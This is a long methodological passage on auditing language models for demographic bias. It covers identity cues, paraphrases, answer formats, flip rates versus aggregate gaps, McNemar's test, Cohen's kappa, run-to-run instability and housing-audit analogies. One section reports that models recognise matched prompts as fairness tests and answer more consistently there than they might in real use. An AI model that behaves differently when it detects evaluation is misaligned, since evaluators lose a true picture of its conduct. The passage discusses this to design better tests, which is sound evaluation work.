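Stating the user's identity, as in "I am a Black woman", makes the group clear, but a model may treat it as a request for a tailored answer. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, across 24 combinations of a task with age, gender or race. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when users stated their identity in their own message, in 9 when the cue was a real chat history, and in 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. Weeber and colleagues suspect that models treat a stated identity as a signal to personalize, and that cues in the user's message have more effect because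 they come later. The tester should therefore put both versions of a cue in the same place. An irrelevant statement such as "I am left-handed" is a useful control, because any personal statement may change some answers.

Chat histories are the most realistic cue and the hardest to control. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and health after real conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest difference was $571, but salaries for two individual histories could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. With one of the models, discussing luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while discussing budgets or job hunting lowered it. On five of seven attributes, the model Kimi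 K2.6 identified the user's group no better than always guessing the most common group would.

A tester who compares a woman's chat about job hunting with a man's chat about luxury hotels may find a gender gap that comes from the difference in topic. Tonneau and colleagues reduced this problem in one of their two sets of chat histories by grouping conversations that began with the same prompt. But matching topics removes a difference that exists in real use, since younger users talk about job hunting more. Unmatched histories are therefore better for measuring whether younger users get lower salary recommendations on average, while testing whether age itself changes the answer to an item requires matched topics.

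### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether conclusions depend on which cue the tester picks. They began with 501 requests for health, salary or legal advice in which the user's race and gender should make no difference, and expanded them into 14.8 million prompts. Four types of cue signaled whether the user was Black or White: a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation and a stated identity. All except dialect also signaled gender. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 answered each prompt with yes, no or a salary.

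For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far each cue moved the average answer from the no-cue answer, then correlated these shifts across questions. The way a prompt signaled identity affected the answers more than which group it signaled. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66. Different lists of names for the same group had nearly identical effects (0.99), and dialect had the least in common with the other cues (0.49).

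The choice of cue also changed the direction of the measured bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by that for White users in each of the nine combinations of task and model. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The count for gender was also eight. A test with a single cue gave the opposite direction from most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

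Those percentages don't mean that a third of such tests would miss a serious bias. Many of the gaps were small, and the direction of a gap near zero changes easily. The ratios for GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, ran from 0.959 to 1.024. The majority of cues can also be wrong. The reversals whose confidence intervals don't overlap are harder to dismiss.

One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a cue with a group. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 identified as Black more than 99% of the users whose prompts stated that they were Black. They identified only 14.5% and 9.7%, respectively, from dialect, and fewer than 2% from chat history. OLMo2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models, apparently because it was responding to the wording itself.

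Weeber and colleagues found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves. Questions that get a "yes" under every cue raise those correlations. Tonneau and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the answer given without a cue. Both studies found that differences between groups depended on the cue.

For aggregate parity, a gap of zero applies only to the cue tested. Testers should use several cues and report the gap for each, because a 4-point advantage under names and a 4-point disadvantage under dialect average to zero. For item-level agreement, both prompts in a pair need the same kind of cue. If one has a Black-coded name and the other has no name, the answer may flip simply because one prompt includes a name. Dialect tests can't fully avoid this problem, since they usually compare a marked dialect with standard English.

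A correlation of 0.98 also does not establish item-level agreement. If Black-coded names lowered every recommended salary by $1,000 compared with White-coded names, the shifts would correlate perfectly even though every answer differed.

### Paraphrases and personas

A paraphrase has to ask the same question as the original. Tonneau and colleagues used "Should I go to the doctor?" and "Should I go to the ER?" as variants of their health prompts, which was harmless because both groups got every variant. The two would be a bad pair in a test of paraphrases, since a symptom can justify an appointment without being an emergency. Neplenbroek and colleagues included a question that asks whether to treat a sleep problem at home *instead of* seeing a doctor, so a "yes" to it means not seeing one. A simple check is to have someone write the correct answer to each wording without seeing the other.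 If the answers differ, the tester has to rewrite the pair or recode one of the answers.

The items have to match too. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the schedule paired Black-coded names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White-coded names. As a result, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the scores of applicants with Black-coded names by 0.32 points. On shared applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. This error can distort an aggregate gap but not a flip rate, because a matched pair compares each application with itself.

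An assigned persona often carries extra instructions. "You are a blunt emergency nurse" implies medical knowledge and short answers as well as a personality. It also differs from "I am an emergency nurse", which describes the user. The best comparison is with another role described at similar length, since adding anything to a prompt can change the answers. Weeber and colleagues found that any cue about the user lowered accuracy by up to seven points when models judged who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit. To control for length, Morla and colleagues tested an instruction to reason step by step alongside an equally long one that didn't ask for reasoning.

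### Answer format and list order

The answer format can affect results as much as the question's wording. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial help with medical bills, rent and education. The models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some minority groups when ranking requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main tests, they presented 12 profiles per field under 40 names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons, covering three racial contrasts and one gender contrast in each field and format. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance.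 After they corrected for this, none of the 36 remained significant, and the reversal did not appear.

The study could have missed small effects. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.5 places in the triage rankings, their method recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect planted disparities of 0.1 or less. In hiring, extra comparisons ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as 0.067 places, the largest that Lukk had found for any group. The lending and triage data could not rule out a penalty that large. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, so the reversal may still occur when a model has to put candidates in strict order. All 36 comparisons are of averages, so they can't rule out flips that cancel each other out.

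Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049. The difference is within the margin of error, so position mattered about as much as demographics, and possibly more. Rotating the candidates so that each group appears equally often in each position removes the position effect from averages but not from individual pairs. To count flips, the tester has to keep a candidate in the same position and change only the name.

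### When a model recognizes the test

Models recognize four copies of one résumé under four names as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the requests it had received earlier and asked what they were for. The models identified every comparison of identical résumés as a fairness test when given a list of possible purposes, and did so 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They also ranked the four copies equally every time.

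The models also ranked candidates equally when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Since the instructions allowed ties, equal ranks were the obvious answer to otherwise identical applications. They don't show whether a model would be consistent in use, where recruiters submit different résumés and a name might change a close decision. Lukk's results suggest that this difference matters. When models divided $10,000 among applicants, racial gaps averaged $36 if the requests differed only in the name and $121 if their content varied too. A test can therefore miss both an aggregate gap and individual flips if the model recognizes that the applications are matched.

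Wording can have a similar effect. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined which pronouns six open models predicted for people with various physical attributes. Prompts that mentioned gender or read like test questions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had coding agents grade texts that all came from one model but were labeled as coming from different models. The labels affected the grades. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Adding "be fair" to a test prompt may therefore make a model more consistent in the test than in ordinary use.

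Sending each version in a separate conversation helps hide the comparison, because the model can't see both. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open question, none described a single application as a fairness test. For rankings, testers can hide the comparison by giving candidates different qualifications and balancing these across groups. To count flips as well, they can submit the same list again with the names swapped.

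*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes checking whether a model recognizes a test, either by searching its reasoning and answers for mentions of being tested or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones. Here too, the result depends on how the model is asked. Vohra and Ravikiran also had models rank applications of differing quality under names that all signaled the same race and gender, so the rankings contained no demographic contrast. The models labeled 74% of these rankings as fairness tests when they chose from a list of purposes, but only 5% when they described the purpose in their own words.

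### Signs that a flip comes from the test material

Some flips are random, and repeating the identical prompt shows how many. Among the rest, a flip probably comes from the material if:

- it occurs with one name but not with others from the same group
- swapping two names from the same group, or adding an irrelevant detail, changes the answer just as often
- the two prompts differ in a number, date, unit or place, or in the order of the answer options
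- a native speaker finds one version odd, ambiguous or exaggerated
- the answer also changes when the prompt goes into another language and back
- someone who sees the two versions separately gives them different correct answers
- the rest of the text contradicts the name or stated identity
- the chat histories differ in topic or length
- it disappears when the candidate keeps the same place in the list

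## Computing both standards from the same results

After running a set of matched prompts, a tester can compute both standards from the same answers. If every answer is yes or no, four counts are enough. For N items under conditions A and B:

| | Yes under B | No under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes under A** | n11 | n10 |
| **No under A** | n01 | n00 |

The flips are in two of the cells. n10 items get a yes under A and a no under B, and n01 items get the reverse. The flip rate adds them:

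Flip rate = (n10 + n01) / N

In the same counts, the aggregate gap is (n11 + n10)/N − (n11 + n01)/N. The n11 cancels, which leaves:

Aggregate gap = (n10 − n01) / N

The flip rate adds the flips in both directions, while the gap subtracts the flips in one direction from those in the other, so the size of the gap can never exceed the flip rate. The two are equal only when every flip goes the same way.

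Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 1,000 applications, first with names from set A and then with names from set B. Model 1 has the same results as the bank's model in the opening example, with every count multiplied by ten.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes under both | 300 | 460 |
| Yes under A only | 200 | 60 |
| Yes under B only | 200 | 20 |
| No under both | 300 | 460 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 8% |
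| Aggregate gap | 0 | 4 points |

Assume for now that both models always give the same answer to the same prompt, so none of the flips is random. Model 1 meets aggregate parity exactly, and Model 2 misses it by 4 points. Yet Model 1 rejects 200 applicants with B names whom it would have approved under A names, while Model 2 rejects only 60 such applicants. A lender can use the gap to see how many approvals one group loses overall, but an applicant needs the flip rate to see how likely it is that the name decided the outcome.

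Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) used the same two cells in *FlipTest* to audit older kinds of classifier. They paired each woman in a dataset with a similar man, then listed the women who had a better outcome than their counterpart and those who had a worse one. They proved that the two lists are equally long exactly when demographic parity holds. When the lists are equal but long, they recommend looking for a subgroup that the classifier disadvantages, though the lists don't prove that there is one.

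### What the rates alone can rule out

Published tests often give only the rate under each condition. These rates still limit the flip rate. If p_A and p_B are the two yes rates, then:

|p_A − p_B| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of (p_A + p_B) and (2 − p_A − p_B)

The upper limit holds because every flip involves one yes and one no, so there can't be more flips than yeses or than noes. When both rates are 50%, the flip rate can be anything from 0 to 100%, where 100% means the model reverses every decision when the name changes. When both rates are 5%, the flip rate can't exceed 10%.

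The same limits apply to accuracy, with "right" and "wrong" in place of "yes" and "no". *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate. They may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

Compressing a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. Developers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that one 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a hard general knowledge exam, and 3–6% on an easier test. When the researchers instead removed parts of a model, answers flipped even at stages where accuracy hadn't changed. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' responses. Compression changed 2.68% of one reward model's decisions but lowered its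 accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points. Those figures imply that about 1.5% of decisions went from right to wrong and 1.2% from wrong to right.

On multiple-choice questions, a table of right and wrong answers doesn't show every change in a model's answers. If the correct answer is A and a model picks B in English and D in Finnish, it is wrong both times, so the change isn't counted as a flip. Measuring item-level agreement therefore requires comparing the options chosen.

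### Testing whether the flips favor one side

Model 2's gap of 4 points could be luck in the choice of applications. McNemar's test checks this by treating each flip as a coin toss. If the names don't favor either side, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other:

χ² = (n10 − n01)² / (n10 + n01)

For Model 1, the result is 0, since 200 flips each way is what fair coins would give on average. For Model 2, it is 40²/80, or 20. An imbalance that large would arise by chance about 8 times in a million, so Model 2 almost certainly favors A names. The zero for Model 1 means only that its flips show no overall lean, and the model could still be responding to names.

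The test also leaves out every item whose answer stays the same. Flips of 60 and 20 among 100,000 applications would give the same χ² of 20, although the gap would be only 0.04 points. A tester should therefore report the gap itself, with a margin of error. An approximate 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(n10 + n01 − (n10 − n01)²/N) / N

Model 2's gap is 4 points, give or take 1.7. Model 1's is 0, give or take 3.9, so its true gap could be almost as large as the one measured for Model 2. Flips in both directions make a gap harder to measure, so the lender would need about five times as many applications to measure Model 1's gap as precisely as Model 2's.

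Statistical software offers several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios. The "exact" version and the version with a continuity correction were so conservative that they often missed real differences. The original formula's false-alarm rate exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of scenarios but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected nearly as many real differences as the original formula.

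The choice of test version can change a conclusion. In one of their examples, 161 cancer patients received further treatment, and their response status changed in one direction for 16 and in the other for 6. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the mid-p version gives 0.035. No version helps much when flips are very rare. Even five flips, all in the same direction, give an exact p-value of 0.06.

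### Why a model that nearly always says no looks consistent

Suppose Model 3 approves only 20 of the 1,000 applications under each set of names, and never the same ones. It would have rejected every applicant it approved if the name had come from the other set. Yet it flips only 40 decisions, 20 in each direction, so its gap is zero and its flip rate is 4%, half of Model 2's. By these figures, it is the most consistent of the three.

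Model 3 scores well because two sets of answers that are nearly all noes can hardly help agreeing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that the same yes rates would produce if the two sets of answers were unrelated:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no higher than the rates alone would produce. Model 1's answers match on 60% of applications, but unrelated answers with the same rates would match on 50%, so its kappa is 0.20. Model 2 has 92% agreement against an expected 49.9%, so its kappa is about 0.84. Model 3 has 96% agreement against an expected 96.1%, so its kappa is slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes similar cases, in which two raters agree almost every time but kappa is low or negative.

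Researchers who compare human raters often regard such results as a fault in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the effect becomes noticeable once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total, and that an alternative measure, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement. That closeness is a drawback in a consistency test, because Model 3's AC1 of 0.96 hides the problem again.

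A weakness of kappa is that it varies with the yes rate even when the number of flips stays the same. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two vets who judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly all the eyes. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that the agreed verdicts split almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rose to 0.77 with the same seven disagreements. A tester should therefore be wary of comparing kappas from tests with very different yes rates.

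It also helps to report agreement separately for each answer. For yes answers, the formula is:

Positive agreement = 2 n11 / (2 n11 + n10 + n01)

The vets' agreement was 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no", so they rarely agreed on which dogs to exclude. Model 3's failure is obvious from its positive agreement, which is zero, compared with 92% for Model 2 and 60% for Model 1.

A model with a high kappa can still favor one set of names. Model 2 is the only one of the three models that measurably does, yet one widely used scale classes its kappa of 0.84 as almost perfect agreement. Kappa and McNemar's test also require independent items. Kowalska and colleagues warn that two eyes from the same dog are not independent, and that treating them as separate cases makes results look more certain than they are. Fifty prompts built from one template raise the same problem. One remedy is to calculate margins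 of error by resampling whole templates instead of single prompts.

### Opposite gaps that cancel between topics

Model 1's table could come from either of two different models. Suppose 500 of the applications are for mortgages and 500 are for car loans. The flips in each direction may be split evenly between the two kinds of loan, so that neither has a gap. Or all 200 flips that favor A names may be mortgages, and all 200 that favor B names may be car loans. The model then approves 70% of mortgages under A names and 30% under B names, and does the opposite for car loans. Both models have the same four counts, so the overall gap, McNemar's test result and kappa are also the same.

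The overall gap is an average of the gaps in each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the items, so gaps of +40 and −40 points in two topics of equal size cancel. The flip rate is also a weighted average, but the rates for each topic can't cancel because they are never negative. A high flip rate with no overall gap is therefore a reason to compute the gap for each topic.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem with figures from a clinical AI agent that makes decisions such as whether to admit a patient. In one scenario, changing the patient's description raised the chance of a yes by 10 percentage points in every case. In another, it raised the chance by 10 points in half the cases and lowered it by 10 in the rest. With 300 cases, McNemar's test detected the first effect 94% of the time and the second only 5% of the time, just above its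 3% false-alarm rate. The flip rates were almost the same, at 12.2% and 11.7%, but most of those flips were random because the simulated agent sometimes changed its answer even when the description stayed the same. With only 100 cases, McNemar's test detected the uniform effect just 44% of the time.

A low overall flip rate can also hide a high rate in one group. Model 2 flips only 80 decisions, but all 80 could be among 100 applications from small farms, which would make their flip rate 80%.

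Cancellation can also involve two features of the person. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it approves 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of Black people and 50% of white people. A matched-pair test would expose the bias, because changing only the race reverses every decision. A tester who compares averages has to compare the approval rates for each combination of race and sex to find it.

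Checking every possible subgroup isn't feasible, since each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. It wouldn't be sensible either because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, a critic could accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it got wrong. The tester should choose topics and combinations before seeing the results and correct for the number of comparisons.

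Averages have hidden differences of this kind in language models. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that demographic indicators had no significant average effect on the scores a model gave to freelancers, but the effect of qualities such as experience and price depended on the freelancer's demographic group. These differences were smaller than the main effects of professional qualities. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports biases in particular occupations that an overall average can hide.

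### When groups ask different questions

A model can pass every matched pair and still serve one group worse, because people don't all ask about the same things. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions on topic X correctly and 70% of those on topic Y, and a user's group never changes its answer. The flip rate is zero and so is the gap on the test. In use, however, 80% of one group's questions are about X, compared with 20% of another's:

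First group: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

Second group: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

The second group gets wrong answers two and a half times as often as the first. Changing how the model handles names or dialects would not help, because it already ignores them. The 15-point gap in accuracy is the difference in how often the groups ask about topic X (60 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the topics (25 points). Raising accuracy on Y from 70% to 80% would cut the gap to 9 points.

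A difference in the questions two groups ask can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model's accuracy is 95% on X and 70% on Y for the first group, and 5 points lower on each topic for the second. If the first group splits its questions equally between X and Y, and the second asks about X 70% of the time, both get 82.5% correct answers. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy in use would see parity, even though every member of the second group would do better by posing as a member of the first.

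To measure how well a model serves each group, a tester therefore needs data on what the groups ask, as well as matched prompts. With both, the tester can compute accuracy twice, once with each group's own mix of questions and once with a common mix. If the accuracy gap between groups disappears under the common mix, it comes from differences in the topics they ask about.

### More than two conditions

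A test in ten languages produces 45 pairs of languages to compare. One summary is average pairwise agreement, the share of matching answers across all items and all pairs. Another is unanimity, the share of items that get the same answer in every language. The two can differ widely. If nine languages always agree and the tenth differs from them on 20% of the items, average pairwise agreement is 96% but unanimity is 80%.

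Adding conditions can lower unanimity but never raise it, because each new language is another chance for an item to fail. Suppose each item has a usual answer, and each language independently departs from it 5% of the time:

| Number of languages | Average pairwise agreement | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 77% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 60% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 36% |

The model is equally reliable in every row, so a unanimity score of 60% is hard to interpret without the number of conditions. A lower score does not by itself show that a model tested in 20 languages is less consistent than one tested in five. Pairwise agreement better indicates whether two particular users would get the same answer. Unanimity matters when a single exception is a problem, as with a policy that has to be the same in every country.

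Comparing the two figures also shows whether disagreements are concentrated in a few items. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran identical prompts ten times for each of 96 combinations of a patient case and a decision. Answers differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. If all the combinations had been equally unstable, about 63% would have had unanimous answers. Instead, 75 of the 96 (78%) did, so all the disagreement came from the other 21, which a reviewer could read individually. Within those 21, about 40% of pairs disagreed.

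Fleiss's kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to several conditions, and Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test in the same way. Fleiss's kappa still depends on how common each answer is. *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating a kappa for each answer category as well as an overall kappa. For aggregate parity, the tester should report the rate under every condition, or at least the largest gap between any two, because gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

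### Comparing open-ended answers

A yes-or-no table works for long answers only when the decision in them is all that matters. If the advice itself has to match, the tester needs a measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. Bouchard adapted word-overlap measures from machine translation and summarization, but two answers can share most of their words and still disagree on the main point. Answers to the same prompt also vary in content, so some difference between two groups is normal.

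Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, address both problems with a method called FiSCo. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The tester asks the question with several names from each group, for example ten men's and ten women's names, and collects the responses.
2. A language model breaks each response into separate claims.
3. For every two responses, the model checks whether each claim in one is supported by the other, contradicted by it, or neither.
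4. A statistical test compares the similarity of responses from different groups with the similarity of responses within each group.

The similarity of two responses is:

S = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

E is the number of supported claims, C the number of contradicted claims and N the number that are neither. By default α is 1 and the other weights are 0, so S is the share of claims that the other response supports. A tip that appears in only one response therefore lowers the score as much as a contradiction does. Xu and colleagues recommend the default for hiring and healthcare, but suggest setting β to 1 for tasks such as rewriting text, so that only contradictions lower the score.

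With ten responses per group, there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. FiSCo flags the question if men's and women's answers are significantly less alike than answers within the same group. Otherwise, it finds no bias.

In validation, FiSCo's similarity measure matched the correct label on 91% of artificial examples and 80% of examples labeled by people, compared with 83% and 77% for the best alternatives. In one illustration, an engineer called "her" plans a master's degree in computer science and one called "him" plans a master's in engineering management. BERTScore, an older measure, gives the two sentences a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1, while FiSCo gives them 0.27. The pair isn't well matched, though, since the first is a software engineer and the second a mechanical engineer. The human labels are also uncertain, because annotators asked which of two texts was closer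 to a third agreed with a kappa of only 0.395 before a reviewer settled disagreements.

The group comparison is much weaker. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write sets of ten responses, two sets for one persona and one for a different persona, and tested whether FiSCo could identify which sets came from the same persona. FiSCo was correct 70% of the time, and the next-best method 67%. FiSCo missed about a quarter of the differences between personas, even though the personas differed widely, such as a female recent graduate and a middle-aged man with over ten years' experience. It also reported a difference in 33–37% of comparisons between sets from the same persona, whereas a test with a 5% threshold should do so in about 5%.

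A likely reason is that the 190 similarity scores come from only 20 responses. One unusual response affects 19 of them, but the test treats the scores as independent. A tester could avoid this by shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

These false alarms make FiSCo's results for actual models hard to interpret. It flagged between 5% of questions (Claude 3 Sonnet, gender) and 37% (Mistral 7B, race). The results also depend on which model checks the claims, since scores from three other checkers correlated at only 0.50 to 0.57 with those from the original.

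FiSCo also doesn't show which group got the better answer. As with the paired political essays, finding that out requires scoring each response's quality and comparing the groups' averages.

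## Separating real sensitivity from random variation

A language model can approve a loan application and reject the same one a minute later. If a tester had changed the applicant's name in between, the rejection would look like a response to the name. To find out how often answers change at random, the tester has to run identical prompts twice and count the changed answers. The result is the **instability floor**, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without it.

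### Why identical prompts get different answers

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler draws one at random. If "approve" has a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the answer should never vary.

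In practice it sometimes does, because the probabilities themselves can differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may be in a different batch each time.

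These differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. The model then generates every later token from a different text. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed only fixes the sampler's random numbers. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch does prevent it, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt such software. But it makes them slower, and someone testing a hosted model usually can't choose it.

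Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much variation remains at temperature 0. They ran four small models on their own computer. Three gave the same decisions every time, and the disagreement rate of the fourth, Phi-3 Mini, fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran on another company's servers, still gave inconsistent decisions in 2.3% of comparisons, down from about 10% at temperature 1.

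Temperature 0 is also the wrong setting for a test if the deployed system uses a higher temperature. At temperature 0, the decision flips only when the chance of approval crosses 50%, so the test can detect a tiny change in that chance and miss a large one.

### How large the floor is

In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a Claude Haiku model as a clinical agent that assesses a patient, orders tests, decides on admission, prescribes and writes up the case. Across ten identical runs of each of 16 invented cases, the agent's results disagreed in 8.7% of pairs of runs.

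Few of the individual decisions had rates close to that average. Runs disagreed 2.2% of the time on whether to escalate to intensive care, 14.2% on whether to admit the patient, and 17.9% on whether to advise caution with controlled substances. A flip rate of 10% would be more than four times the run-to-run rate for intensive care but well below the rate for advice on controlled substances. The prompts gave no criteria for that advice, so some of the disagreement may come from an unclear question. The figures for single decisions are also imprecise because there were only 16 cases.

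Across six models, the floor for all decisions together ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two extremes were Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, which are also the two smallest models whose size is public, so size is a poor guide to the floor. Each model ran at its default settings, and differences in those settings may explain some of the range. A tester can't use another model's floor or estimate one from a few cases. An earlier run with four cases gave 13.6% for the Claude model and suggested that two of the six decisions never changed.

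In a small pilot, changing the patient's description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 decisions, while 5 flipped when the description was left unchanged. Without the second figure as a floor, a tester could easily mistake the 6 flips for bias. Even this comparison was flawed, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the reference prompts had extra wording at the prescribing step.

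### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate gives the square of the name's effect, which is much smaller than the effect itself.

Take one case. Let p be the chance of a yes under condition A and q the chance under condition B, and let every run be independent. Two runs under the same condition disagree if the first is a yes and the second a no, or the reverse:

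Floor under A = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Floor under B = 2q(1 − q)

The average of the two floors is therefore:

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

With one run under each condition, a flip is a yes under A and a no under B, or the reverse:

Expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (q − p)². So:

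**Expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²**

Suppose a name raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.5. The floors are 0.48 and 0.50, with an average of 0.49. Adding the square of the change, 0.01, gives an expected flip rate of 0.50. A 10-point increase in the chance of approval therefore raises the flip rate one percentage point above the average floor.

The tester needs to measure the floor under both conditions. If the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the expected flip rate is 46%, which is below the 48% floor under the first condition. A tester who measured only that floor might conclude that the name made the model more consistent.

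A flip rate within the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. In the example with 0.4 and 0.5, a tester would need about 19,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the extra percentage point in the flip rate, even if they knew the floor exactly. A signed paired test such as McNemar's would need only about 385 cases, with a single run per condition. *Belief-Sim* (2026) adds that a model with a low flip rate may still respond to demographics indirectly, through features that correlate with them.

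But the signed test still misses opposite effects that cancel out across cases, as in the earlier simulation. The squares in the identity can't cancel, but they are usually too small to measure. To find these opposite effects, a tester can repeat each case under both conditions and compare the yes rates, but this takes many runs. With ten runs per condition, the tester could reliably detect only a shift of roughly 60 percentage points in a single case. It is often more practical to group cases in which the effect should go the same way, such as all mortgage applications.

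### Gross and net differences in housing tests

Researchers who study housing discrimination have argued about the same problem for decades. In a paired test, a white tester and a minority tester visit the same landlord or agent and make the same enquiry. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* defines two measures of the outcomes. The gross measure is the share of tests in which only the white tester gets favorable treatment. The net measure is that share minus the share in which only the minority tester does. In a prompt test, the gross measure would be the share of pairs that flip in one direction, and the net measure would be the aggregate gap.

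The gross and net measures can give very different impressions. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) reports results from a national study of the US rental market. When a white and a Black tester both met an agent, the agent told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of tests and the Black tester about more in 18.5%. The gross measure is 27.5% and the net measure is 9 percentage points.

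The gross measure overstates discrimination because some differences are due to chance. For instance, another renter may take a flat between the two visits. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of showing a flat to a white tester and a 40% chance of showing it to a minority tester. Only the white tester sees it in 30% of tests, and only the minority tester in 20%. The net measure is the difference between these figures, which matches the real gap of 10 points, while the gross measure is 30%, three times the real gap.

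The net measure relies on the assumption that every test favoring the minority tester does so by chance. If some agents deliberately favor minority testers, or steer white testers away from certain buildings, their behavior cancels out discrimination elsewhere and the net measure understates the total. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) acknowledges this risk and also quotes the 2012 research team, which preferred the net measure because gross measures "reflect a lot of random differences in treatment".

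In a pilot, researchers on the previous national study sent three testers to the same place, two of them of the same race. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describes the difference between the two same-race testers as a direct measure of randomness, which makes it the counterpart of an instability floor. According to Pitingolo and Ross, the pilot gave no sign that the net measure understated discrimination. They add that steering was far too rare to explain the gap between the gross and net measures, which was often 30 to 40 points in tests of homes for sale. The pilot covered only two sites, but together these findings reasonably support using the net measure in housing.

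That argument doesn't automatically apply to language models. It depends on evidence that systematic effects in opposite directions were rare among landlords, and a model may well favor one group on some topics and another on others. Repeating a prompt costs much less than sending a third tester, so someone testing a model can check this for each type of decision. Whether it is wrong to decide a person's application by chance at all is a separate question.

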